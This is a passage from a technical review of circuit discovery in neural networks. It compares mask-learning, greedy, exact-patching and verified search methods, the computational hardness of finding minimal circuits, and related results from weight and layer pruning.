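Measured by compactness, a one-shot ranking with EAP-IG beats the standard version of the leaderboard's best method. The version in the last row samples budgets on a logarithmic scale, so more of the training goes to small circuits. This nearly closes the gap with EAP-IG and lowers CPR only slightly. Edge Pruning does badly on compactness partly because a mask trained for one size is a poor guide to the order of edges in much smaller circuits.

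The same trade-off is stronger for masks over individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1. Over eight tasks, learning the masks raised the average CPR from 1.5 to 6.2 but lowered compactness from 0.60 to 0.56. Drawing small budgets more often gave a CPR of 3.9 and a compactness of 0.62, both better than without learning.

One attention head gives clearer evidence that context helps. The name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small looks harmful under noising, and Arora and colleagues found that integrated gradients also rank it among the lowest heads. Matryoshka Attribution and the other mask-learning methods give it a high score, probably because they mostly measure the head while many other components are missing, as they are in a small circuit, and the head helps under those conditions.

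The same experiments show how training can fail. One variant fully keeps or fully patches each component in the forward run and passes the gradients straight through to the scores. On IOI, its CPR in GPT-2 small was 1.78, close to the standard version's 1.83. In Qwen-2.5, its CPR was 0.25, no better than a random ranking, while the standard version reached 1.57. The standard version's results also varied between runs on the harder school science questions in Llama 3.1, where CPR had a standard deviation of 0.43 across three random seeds.

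### JuntaLearner and witnesses

Matryoshka Attribution patches everything outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit does alone, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself and measures the damage. To draw a set of *k* heads to patch, JuntaLearner adds random noise to each head's trainable weight and selects the *k* heads with the highest totals.

For Llama 3.1, which has 1,024 heads, *k* shrinks from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. A random set of 142 heads contains any given pair about 2% of the time, so early training regularly removes a head together with its backup, which training on single heads never does.

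Vaidyanathan and colleagues can also stop backups from responding at all. They hold some components downstream of the patched set at their clean values, and call these components witnesses. If *M* is the patched set, *W* the witnesses and *Y* the task metric, the score is

$$Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, } M \text{ corrupted, } W \text{ held at clean values}).$$

The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

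In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, ordinary noising gives the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. Averaging over choices of witnesses changes these effects to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers, so the name movers, which normally perform the task, now rank first.

Witnesses help only with components that change their output when another fails. In the OR gate built by Chen and colleagues, both heads always output 1. Holding the second head at its clean value while patching the first makes no difference, because the second would have output 1 anyway. Only patching both heads together reveals this kind of redundancy.

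Witnesses have added little so far, and the default settings for all three models use none. Holding every eligible component fixed lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1. On Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to their task but less faithful and less damaging to remove.

### A near tie with one-at-a-time scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with other methods on 15 model-task pairs and also measured how specific each circuit is to its task. Their net score is the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task, which they call the kill score, minus the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit does 0.9 damage to its own task and an average of 0.2 to the others, its net score is 0.7.

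| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head patching, ranked by sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single-head patching, ranked by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The default does no more than 0.01 better than testing each head alone and sorting the results. Ranking the same exact effects by sign instead of magnitude improves the scores by 0.07 to 0.09. All three scores are higher when the circuit includes heads that support the right answer, and ranking by magnitude mixes in heads that oppose it. For these tasks, how harmful heads were treated therefore mattered far more than accounting for interactions.

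The first row overstates what tuning would gain in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried between 24 and 76 settings for each pair and, for each measure, reported the setting with the highest score. Some of the reported settings will have come out ahead by luck, whereas the single-head ranking involved no such selection.

Training on shrinking sets beat training on single heads in all nine comparisons (three scores on three models), but the size of the advantage is uncertain because each difference was smaller than one standard deviation of its estimate. The comparisons also aren't independent, because the three scores come from the same runs.

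The two results can both be true. JuntaLearner estimates effects from a limited number of random draws, whereas exact patching measures every head on every prompt, so training on single heads is a noisy version of exact patching. When training on sets, the gain from capturing interactions between heads may roughly offset the loss from sampling, in which case it would perform about as well as exact patching.

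Interactions between heads can be large. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers and backups together does far more damage than their separate effects predict. A greedy ranking that ignores these interactions can still score well if the most important heads also have large effects alone and few heads are misplaced. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner's default and the exact ranking were within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every task and score. On Llama 3.1, the largest of the three models, the default was ahead on all three scores when averaged over tasks. The amount of training it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads.

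The tie was also found for heads, not edges. Edge Pruning's circuits were much more faithful than ACDC's on the varied IOI prompts, although ACDC also measures exact effects. Greedy choice may be a greater disadvantage among 32,000 edges than among 144 heads, but the two comparisons differ in too many other ways to settle this.

#### Each method does best on what it trains for

Matryoshka Attribution was more faithful than JuntaLearner's default on 8 of the 15 pairs, but the default had the higher kill score on 12 and the higher net score on 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the direction of patching. Arora and colleagues found the same effect within their own method. When they trained the method to patch the top-ranked components instead of the rest, it did better on tests that remove the circuit and worse on tests that isolate the circuit.

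Gradient descent over all components can account for interactions between them, but only those that occur in the kind of run it trains on. As with noising and denoising, a circuit that is sufficient for the task can differ from one whose removal destroys the task, so a better search for one won't necessarily find the other.

### Starting from attribution scores

Training a mask takes much more compute than calculating gradient scores once, so some researchers use the scores as a starting point for training. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combine edge attribution patching with Edge Pruning. They first delete the edges with the lowest scores, setting the threshold low enough to keep most doubtful edges. They then set the starting keep weights of the remaining edges according to their scores.

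On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, the hybrid's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.188 from the full model, compared with 0.190 for Edge Pruning alone. The hybrid also took 46% less time to find its circuit. That circuit matched the one Wang and colleagues found by hand slightly less closely, with an accuracy of 0.759 against 0.772 for Edge Pruning. Attribution patching alone had an accuracy of 0.698.

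The hybrid kept all four S-inhibition heads, while attribution patching dropped some of them when it had to choose a small circuit directly. Gu and colleagues say this happened because the heads act through the name movers and so have little individual importance. That can't be the whole explanation, because exact noising ranks one of them, 8.6, as the most important head in the model when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. The gradient estimates may be inaccurate for these heads, or their importance may be spread over many edges with low scores. Either way, with a loose first filter, the final choice of edges depends on a method that can measure them together.

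An edge that gets a low starting weight from its score can still recover during training, but an edge that the filter deletes cannot. Two fully redundant edges can both score 0, so even a lenient threshold may remove both. Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one model and did not tune the threshold, so it is unclear how lenient the filter needs to be for other tasks and models.

The first step of Matryoshka Attribution already produces an attribution ranking, so it gets a similar head start without a separate stage. The method deletes no components, so later steps can correct any mistake in that ranking.

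### Reinforcement learning

MechRL, the agent that removes edges one at a time for a reward based on faithfulness, also evaluates whole circuits, but it makes discrete choices instead of adjusting keep weights, so it never has to round a half-kept edge. Reinforcement learning can use rewards that have no gradient, such as accuracy. In principle, the agent can learn to make a deletion that looks bad at first if it leads to a better circuit later, which ACDC can't do. However, its training signal is weaker than a gradient. One backward pass gives a separate direction for every edge, whereas MechRL gets one number for a long series of deletions and needs many attempts to learn which of them mattered.

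## What can be proved about finding minimal circuits

Mask learning and reinforcement learning judge whole circuits, but neither can prove that no smaller circuit would do. Whether any method can prove this depends on what "minimal" means. Suppose faithfulness is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit, listed here from strongest to weakest:

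| Kind | Condition on a faithful circuit |
|---|---|
| Smallest (cardinally minimal) | No faithful circuit has fewer components |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of its components, large or small, breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it |

A circuit that meets one condition also meets all the weaker ones. Quasi-minimality is a very weak condition, since the full model meets it if removing one particular head makes the model fail.

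### Where greedy deletion stops

Like ACDC, greedy deletion here goes through the components in order and removes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. Suppose components P and Q each add 1 to the output and N subtracts 1. The full model outputs 1, and a circuit is faithful if it also outputs 1.

| Kept | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and N | 1 | Yes |
| P and Q | 2 | No |
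| N with either P or Q | 0 | No |
| P alone or Q alone | 1 | Yes |
| N alone | −1 | No |
| Nothing | 0 | No |

Removing any single component from the full set makes it unfaithful, so greedy deletion keeps all three, whatever order it tests them in. But removing Q and N together leaves P, which is faithful on its own. The full set is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal. Adding more cancelling pairs like Q and N makes the difference in size between the greedy result and the smallest faithful circuit arbitrarily large. With ten pairs, greedy deletion keeps 21 components, although P alone is still faithful.

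This happens because the faithfulness test is not monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Here P passes the test, but adding Q raises the output to 2 and adding N lowers it to 0.

With a monotone test, one pass of greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, it would have some component *c* that the smaller one lacks. When the search tested *c*, removing it would have left a circuit that still contained the smaller one. That circuit would have been faithful by monotonicity, so the search would have removed *c*.

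Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains A, or both B and C, which makes faithfulness monotone. If the search tests A first, it removes A and must then keep B and C. If it tests B or C first, it ends with A alone.

Without monotonicity, a single pass may not even reach a locally minimal circuit. This happens with P, Q and N if we now let a circuit pass when its output is at least 1. A search that tests them in that order keeps P and Q, since removing either one from the full set gives 0, and then removes N. It stops with P and Q, although it could now remove either one. Repeating the passes until nothing more can be removed always gives a locally minimal circuit, but ACDC makes only one pass.

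### Which circuit questions are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the time needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. They considered circuits made of single neurons in multilayer perceptrons. They count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

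| Question | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most *u* neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder |
| Can removing at most *u* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most *u* neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some *u* neurons include a member of every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
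| How many faithful circuits are there? | #P-complete (a counting version of NP-complete) | #P-hard |
| What is a subset-minimal circuit of any size? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What is a quasi-minimal circuit of any size? | Efficient | Unknown |

The proof for small faithful circuits converts the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains *k* points that are all linked to one another, into a neural network. The network has one neuron for each point and one for each link. A link neuron fires only if the circuit includes the neurons for both of its points, and the output fires only if enough link neurons do. For *k* = 3, a working circuit with eight neurons (three for points, three for links, the input and the output) exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. Each link neuron is an AND gate, so the difficulty comes from interactions between components.

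The small-circuit problem often stays hard when the network is restricted, for example to a few layers. Even when the requested circuit is small, every known method needs a search that grows steeply with the circuit's size. Accepting a near-optimal answer doesn't help in general either. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, as well as several kinds of randomised algorithm.

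The two columns differ in how hard it is to check a proposed circuit. For a given input, running the circuit once is enough, so the search can be translated into a logic puzzle for a SAT solver, a type of program that often solves large puzzles despite their worst-case difficulty. A claim about every possible input is much harder to check. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere.

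#### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is easy because the search needs only one component whose removal breaks it. Put the components in any order. Removing none of them leaves the model faithful, and removing all of them presumably doesn't, so somewhere along the list the circuit must break. Binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range:

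1. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains.
2. If the circuit is faithful, look for the break further along. If not, look earlier.
3. Continue until removing the first *j* components is safe but removing the first *j* + 1 isn't.

Suppose there are eight components, and that removing the first four is safe, removing the first six is not, and removing the first five is. The circuit then consists of components 6, 7 and 8, and removing component 6 breaks it. These tests don't show that component 7 or 8 matters.

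This takes at most 15 tests on GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. One pass of greedy deletion gives a stronger guarantee but takes 32,491 tests. Repeating the passes gives the strongest guarantee of the three but could take about 528 million tests.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, although it is unlikely to solve the harder problems. A single pass is certain to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but it may not end with one. In the example where an output of at least 1 was enough, the pass ended with P and Q, neither of which was essential.

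### What hardness says about trained models

These theorems rule out an algorithm that is both fast and correct on every network, unless P = NP. They don't show that the smallest circuit in any particular network is hard to find. The proofs use networks built to encode hard problems, and there is no particular reason to expect GPT-2 small to contain such a problem.

The theorems also don't establish how often greedy search fails, or by how much. A heuristic can find the smallest circuit in most trained models and still fail on specially built ones. Hardness describes how computing time grows with network size, so it has little bearing on a network small enough to search completely.

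Trained networks could be easier to search than the worst case. Redundancy, for example, increases the number of faithful circuits a search can find, although it also leaves researchers with more competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier to search, but think the mixed results of existing methods count against this. That evidence is fairly weak, because inaccurate attribution scores and unstable faithfulness measures also produce mixed results.

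The choice of components also limits the conclusions. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models. However, they don't directly show how hard it is to choose among whole attention heads.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Most circuit searches test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves it over a continuous region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel.

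The method joins the full network to a copy in which everything outside the circuit has fixed values, and gives both the same input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in the region. It calculates bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Greedy deletion removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit is still faithful.

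The experiments used four small vision networks with 8 to 72 components. For each circuit, the researchers took three images, usually of the same class, and ran greedy deletion twice. One run tested the circuits on the three images alone, and the other required a proof for the region around each image.

| Network's task | Components | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the region | Average time, proved |
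|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. This comparison favours the proofs because the sampled search used only unperturbed images. Adding perturbed images would take much less computation than proving circuits, and the experiment doesn't show how much it would reduce the failures.

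The guarantee also becomes less useful as the region grows, because the proved circuit can include almost the whole network and so explain little. When each pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proved circuit included 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

#### Making the test monotone

The same approach can cover patching. The verifier checks every value that the excluded components could take on inputs in some region, instead of giving them one fixed value. Combining this with the proof over inputs can make faithfulness monotone. Adding a component to the circuit fixes it at its clean value, which the verifier has already checked as one possible patch. The larger circuit therefore has fewer cases to check, all of which the smaller circuit has passed.

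The argument requires the patched values to vary independently. Suppose P, Q and N can each take any value from 0 to 1 when patched, and N's value is subtracted from the output. If Q and N always rise and fall together, they cancel, so P alone passes. Adding Q to the circuit fixes Q at 1 while N still varies, so the circuit fails. If Q and N can vary separately, P alone fails too, and only the full set passes. This makes the test monotone, but it does so by ruling out P alone, the small circuit that greedy deletion missed.

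The minimality guarantee depends on the assumption that the values of a network's components vary independently. This may not hold in a trained network, where components often respond to the same input. The proof that a particular circuit is faithful does not depend on this assumption.

#### A lower bound on circuit size

A monotone test sometimes lets us prove that a circuit is the smallest faithful one. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks the full model. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, because otherwise the broken model would still contain the whole circuit. The smallest set that meets this requirement is also the smallest faithful circuit.

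In the example where either A alone or B and C together are enough, the blocking sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. The smallest set that shares a member with each of them is {A}, so this method finds A, even though greedy deletion may end with B and C. Listing every blocking set is usually impractical, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this on 50 digit images, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, greedy deletion found a circuit as small as the lower bound, so no smaller circuit could pass the test. Greedy deletion can therefore find a smallest circuit in a trained network, although it isn't guaranteed to. Binary search was the fastest method but found larger circuits, and the search through blocking sets was the slowest.

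Applying these proofs to language models would require much better verifiers. Current ones can handle some image networks with millions of parameters but still work poorly on transformers.

### Trying every circuit

In a tiny network, researchers can avoid the search problem by testing every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

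They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons and various logic gates, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one.

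The 85 circuits counted in the XOR network are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because one working circuit can contain another and the test covered only the final answer, not how closely the circuit's output matched the model's. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

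Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't test every circuit in it, so they examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Deleting in several random orders

A way to improve on greedy deletion that takes less compute is to repeat it in different orders and keep the smallest result. In the example with A, B and C, two thirds of the possible orders end with A alone, so eight random orders would almost certainly find it. Repeating would not help with P, Q and N, because greedy deletion stops there before removing anything, whatever the order.

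Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, used this approach on a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of a person's movements. They wanted to find the components that make its predictions follow the Doppler law, by which the frequency shift is proportional to the person's speed towards or away from the radar. Their search works as follows:

1. Add whichever component most improves agreement with the law, until the circuit recovers a target share of the full model's score.
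2. Remove unnecessary components in eight random orders and keep the smallest circuit, using the score to break ties.
3. Raise the target and continue from that circuit.

The targets rose from 30% to 90%. The final circuit contained 9 of the model's 18 components and recovered 91% of the score. At the three lowest targets, the search returned the same circuit of two attention heads and one MLP block.

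At each target, the search removes only components added since the previous target, so a component from an earlier target stays even if a later addition makes it redundant. The nine-component circuit may therefore not be the smallest, or even subset-minimal. Eighteen components have only 262,144 subsets, so a complete search might have been feasible and would have shown how close the greedy search came to the smallest circuit. The results also don't separate the benefit of using eight deletion orders from that of the rest of the procedure.

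### When several circuits pass

Even a perfect search may not have a unique answer. P alone and Q alone are both faithful and as small as possible. Neither describes the full model, which uses P, Q and N together. Larger models can contain similar duplication. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step.

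Such circuits may be interchangeable descriptions of the model, or they may describe different computations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two faithful circuits share few edges, but different edges could still carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

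Faithfulness scores may not identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method, so size could not distinguish them. Sometimes the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out data.

Adding the other standard criteria doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed circuits that are faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions, even though a smaller circuit also meets all three. They also found incomplete circuits that become complete when a component is removed.

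The right further criterion depends on what the circuit is for. Disabling a behaviour requires a set of components whose removal leaves no other circuit able to produce it, which in the small example means both P and Q. For a description that holds under many conditions, researchers could require faithfulness across a range of inputs and patches, which would keep all three components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses another requirement, that the discovered circuit should change little when researchers replace the examples that define the behaviour.

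Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if a circuit lets researchers predict and control the model well enough for their purpose. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough for researchers who do want a single explanation, because one extra component is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring a causal justification for everything the circuit leaves out.

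## Evidence from neural network pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. The parts can be single weights (the numbers that training adjusts), neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Pruning resembles circuit search because both involve choosing a set of parts that can be removed with the least damage. Researchers have worked on pruning since the 1980s, and several of their experiments directly compare choosing parts one at a time with choosing them jointly.

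### Two weights that cancel

The simplest pruning method removes the weights closest to zero. A more careful one estimates how much each removal would raise the loss, the error that training minimises. Let *w̄* be the trained weights and *w* the weights after pruning. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and for small changes

$$L(w) - L(\bar w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j (w_i-\bar w_i)\,H_{ij}\,(w_j-\bar w_j),$$

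where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Removing weight *i* alone costs ½*H*ᵢᵢ*w̄*ᵢ². Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, ranks weights by this cost and ignores the rest of the matrix. Removing two weights costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}H_{11}\bar w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{22}\bar w_2^2 + H_{12}\,\bar w_1\bar w_2,$$

and the last term is their interaction. Suppose weights A and B both equal 1, with a curvature of 1 each and −0.9 between them. This can happen when they multiply inputs that nearly always have opposite signs, so that their contributions mostly cancel. Removing one leaves the other unopposed. A third weight, C, is independent of both and costs 0.3 to remove.

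| Removed | Cost |
|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 |
| C and either A or B | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

To remove two weights, greedy pruning removes C first and then A or B, which raises the loss by 0.8. The best choice is to remove A and B, which raises it by 0.1.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which followed in 1992, also removes one weight at a time, but it uses the whole matrix to adjust the remaining weights after each removal. In the example, removing A now lowers B from 1 to 0.1 and raises the loss by only 0.095. Removing C would raise it by 0.3, so the method removes A first. Removing B then adds 0.005, and the greedy search finds the best pair to remove. A circuit search can't make this adjustment because the model's weights are frozen.

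### Choosing the weights jointly

Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, put the interactions into the selection itself. With *y*ᵢ = 1 for a removed weight and 0 for a kept one, they minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j \bar w_i y_i\,H_{ij}\,\bar w_j y_j$$

for a fixed number of removals. This objective has the pairwise terms that Nikankin and colleagues' integer program for circuits leaves out. Exact solvers can't handle it for networks of realistic size, so the team used local search. They drew several random variations on removing the smallest weights, kept the one with the lowest measured loss, and then repeatedly swapped a removed weight for a kept one when the swap lowered the estimated cost. In the example, swapping C for B takes the cost from 0.8 to 0.1.

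The table shows accuracy after pruning without adjusting the remaining weights, as in a circuit search. WoodFisher is a 2020 method based on Optimal Brain Surgeon that scores weights individually.

| Network | Weights removed | Smallest weights | WoodFisher | Joint selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet (handwritten digits) | 80% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| MLPNet | 95% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
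| MLPNet | 98% | 32.3% | 34.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet20 (small photographs) | 80% | 54.0% | 52.1% | 61.3% |
| MobileNet (ImageNet photographs) | 60% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 43.1% |

On the smaller networks, joint selection helped more as the team removed more weights. Part of that gain came from the search comparing whole candidates by their measured loss, not from the interaction terms. On MobileNet, the largest network in the study, joint selection had no clear advantage.

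Adjusting the remaining weights mattered far more there. With 60% of MobileNet's weights removed, the adjustment raised accuracy to 66.4% after joint selection and to 66.3% after removing the smallest weights. But on ResNet20 with 80% removed, it lowered the jointly pruned network's accuracy from 61.3% to 51.3%. Yu and colleagues suspect that large adjustments move the network too far for the quadratic estimate to stay accurate.

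*Fast as CHITA* (Benbaki, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made joint selection much faster. Researchers usually estimate *H* from the gradients on about a thousand training examples or fewer. CHITA stores those gradients instead of building *H*, which would have a trillion entries for a million weights. The problem then becomes a regression with at most *k* nonzero coefficients. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step on the weights and sets all but the *k* largest to zero, so a weight that drops out can return later. It removed 80% of a network's 4.2 million weights in under a minute, whereas Combinatorial Brain Surgeon takes hours on a network of that size.

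A second version, CHITA++, prunes in stages and recomputes the quadratic model at each one. All the methods below also adjust the remaining weights:

| Network and share removed | WoodFisher | Combinatorial Brain Surgeon | CHITA | CHITA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet, 98% | 38.3% | 55.5% | 46.3% | 90.7% |
| ResNet20, 90% | 11.5% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| MobileNet, 70% | 29.4% | 55.1% | 59.4% | 66.4% |

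Recomputing the model helped much more than optimising a single model better, at least on the first two networks. Part of that gain must come from readjusting the weights at every stage. But the result agrees with the integer-programming experiments on circuits, where optimising inaccurate scores better helped little. Benbaki and colleagues likewise warn that a good solution to their own objective doesn't guarantee an accurate network.

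Retraining narrows the differences further. In tests that alternated pruning with retraining on ResNet50, CHITA reached 75.3% accuracy with 90% of the weights removed, and WoodFisher reached 75.2%. With 98% removed, the gap was still large, with CHITA at 69.8% and WoodFisher at 65.6%.

### A greedy search with a guarantee

Greedy selection can also have a proven guarantee without submodularity, the condition behind the classic 63% guarantee. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (Ye, Gong et al., 2020) gives one for networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of their neurons' outputs. The search starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the loss most. After *n* steps, the gap between the loss and the lowest loss that any weighted average of all the neurons could achieve is at most a constant divided by *n*. If the original network is large enough to fit its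 training data even after small changes to the labels, the loss itself falls at least as fast as 1/*n*².

The proof relies on letting the search pick the same neuron more than once. In one of their examples, the target outputs on two data points are 0 and 1. One neuron outputs (−0.5, 1) and another (2, 1). Choosing the first four times and the second once gives

$$\frac{4\,(-0.5,\,1) + (2,\,1)}{5} = (0,\,1),$$

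which is exactly right. Greedy removal can use each neuron only once, and on this network of 43 neurons its loss never falls below 0.03. As *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) points out, picking a neuron repeatedly is equivalent to changing its output weight. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to circuits, which can keep a head or patch it but can't count it four times.

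For deep networks, Ye and colleagues ran the search one layer at a time, from input to output, and then retrained the pruned network. On ImageNet, they compared this search with greedy removal at two sizes of ResNet34 and two of MobileNetV2. In all four comparisons, adding neurons gave 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points more accuracy than removing them, and the pruned networks needed about the same computation or less. The theory doesn't cover these deep networks, and the retraining may have hidden some of the difference between the two selections.

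### Pruning one layer at a time

Language models have billions of weights, so most methods prune each layer separately and try to keep its output close to the original. SparseGPT does this with a fast approximation of Optimal Brain Surgeon. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) shows that both methods make greedy choices within a layer, and proposes allowing fractional keep-or-remove choices and optimising them together. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) uses the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon objective and processes the weights in blocks.

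*OPTIMA* (2025) shows how much the choice of weights within a layer matters. It improves the adjustment of the remaining weights after another method has chosen which ones to remove. On Llama 3.1 8B, two quite different selections scored 0.3 points apart after this adjustment, with average benchmark scores of 56.7% for Wanda's selection and 57.0% for SparseGPT's. Wanda's selection scored 55.7% without adjustment.

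A small error in an early layer can grow or shrink as it passes through later ones, and methods that handle one layer at a time don't detect this. Both *PATCH* (2025) and *Compression Trinity* (2026) describe global methods, which optimise all the layers together, as often more accurate but needing more computing resources. *StructPrune* (2025), which decides jointly how much to remove from each layer and what to remove, is designed to reduce the memory that global optimisation needs.

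### Searching across layers by evolution

*EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumption that damage adds up across layers. In Llama 3 8B, removing one set of attention and MLP blocks raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 5.5 to 188. Removing the same blocks plus some others raised it to only 24. Adding up the separate damage can't predict this, because the sum can only grow as more blocks are removed. For random sets of two layers, the separate effects predicted the joint effect well, but the relationship weakened as the sets grew.

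Their search method compares whole models:

1. Start with one model that meets the size target.
2. Make a number of copies. In each, compress one part more and another part less, so the total size stays the same.
3. Test all the copies on a little text, then the best few on more text, and finally the survivors against the original candidate.
4. Keep whichever gives outputs closest to the full model's, measured by KL divergence, and return to step 2.

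Step 2 can undo an earlier choice, like the swaps in Combinatorial Brain Surgeon, but EvoPress measures the model directly instead of using the quadratic estimate. To check the search against the true optimum, EvoPress groups Llama 3 8B's 32 layers into 16 pairs of neighbouring layers and tries all 8,008 ways of removing six pairs. The search found the best one after 56 evaluations. EvoPress also proves that the search converges quickly when the parts' effects add up, but in that case ranking the parts would also find the best set.

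#### One-shot, greedy and global removal of layers

The most useful comparison for circuit research is between two methods of removing layers from Llama 2 7B. Shortened Llama ranks the layers by removing each one alone from the intact model. SLEB removes layers greedily, measuring the remaining layers again after every removal. The figures are perplexities on C4, a collection of web text, where the intact model scores 7.0.

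| Share removed | Shortened Llama (one-shot) | SLEB (greedy) | EvoPress (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10.4 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| 25% | 14.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 37.5% | 26.1 | 20.9 | 19.9 |
| 50% | 87.4 | 58.6 | 40.1 |
| Time on one GPU | 8 minutes | 70 to 184 minutes | 31 to 58 minutes |

When up to a quarter of the model was removed, measuring again after each removal accounted for almost all of the gain. With a quarter removed, SLEB's model did better than the global search's model on another set of texts. The global search was clearly better only when half the model was removed, and at that point every version was badly damaged. The global search was also faster than the greedy search, which has to test every remaining layer at every step.

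Some of EvoPress's advantage may come from its ability to remove a layer's attention heads while keeping its MLP block. On another model, Mistral 7B, restricting EvoPress to removing whole layers raised the model's perplexity at half size from 54 to 100.

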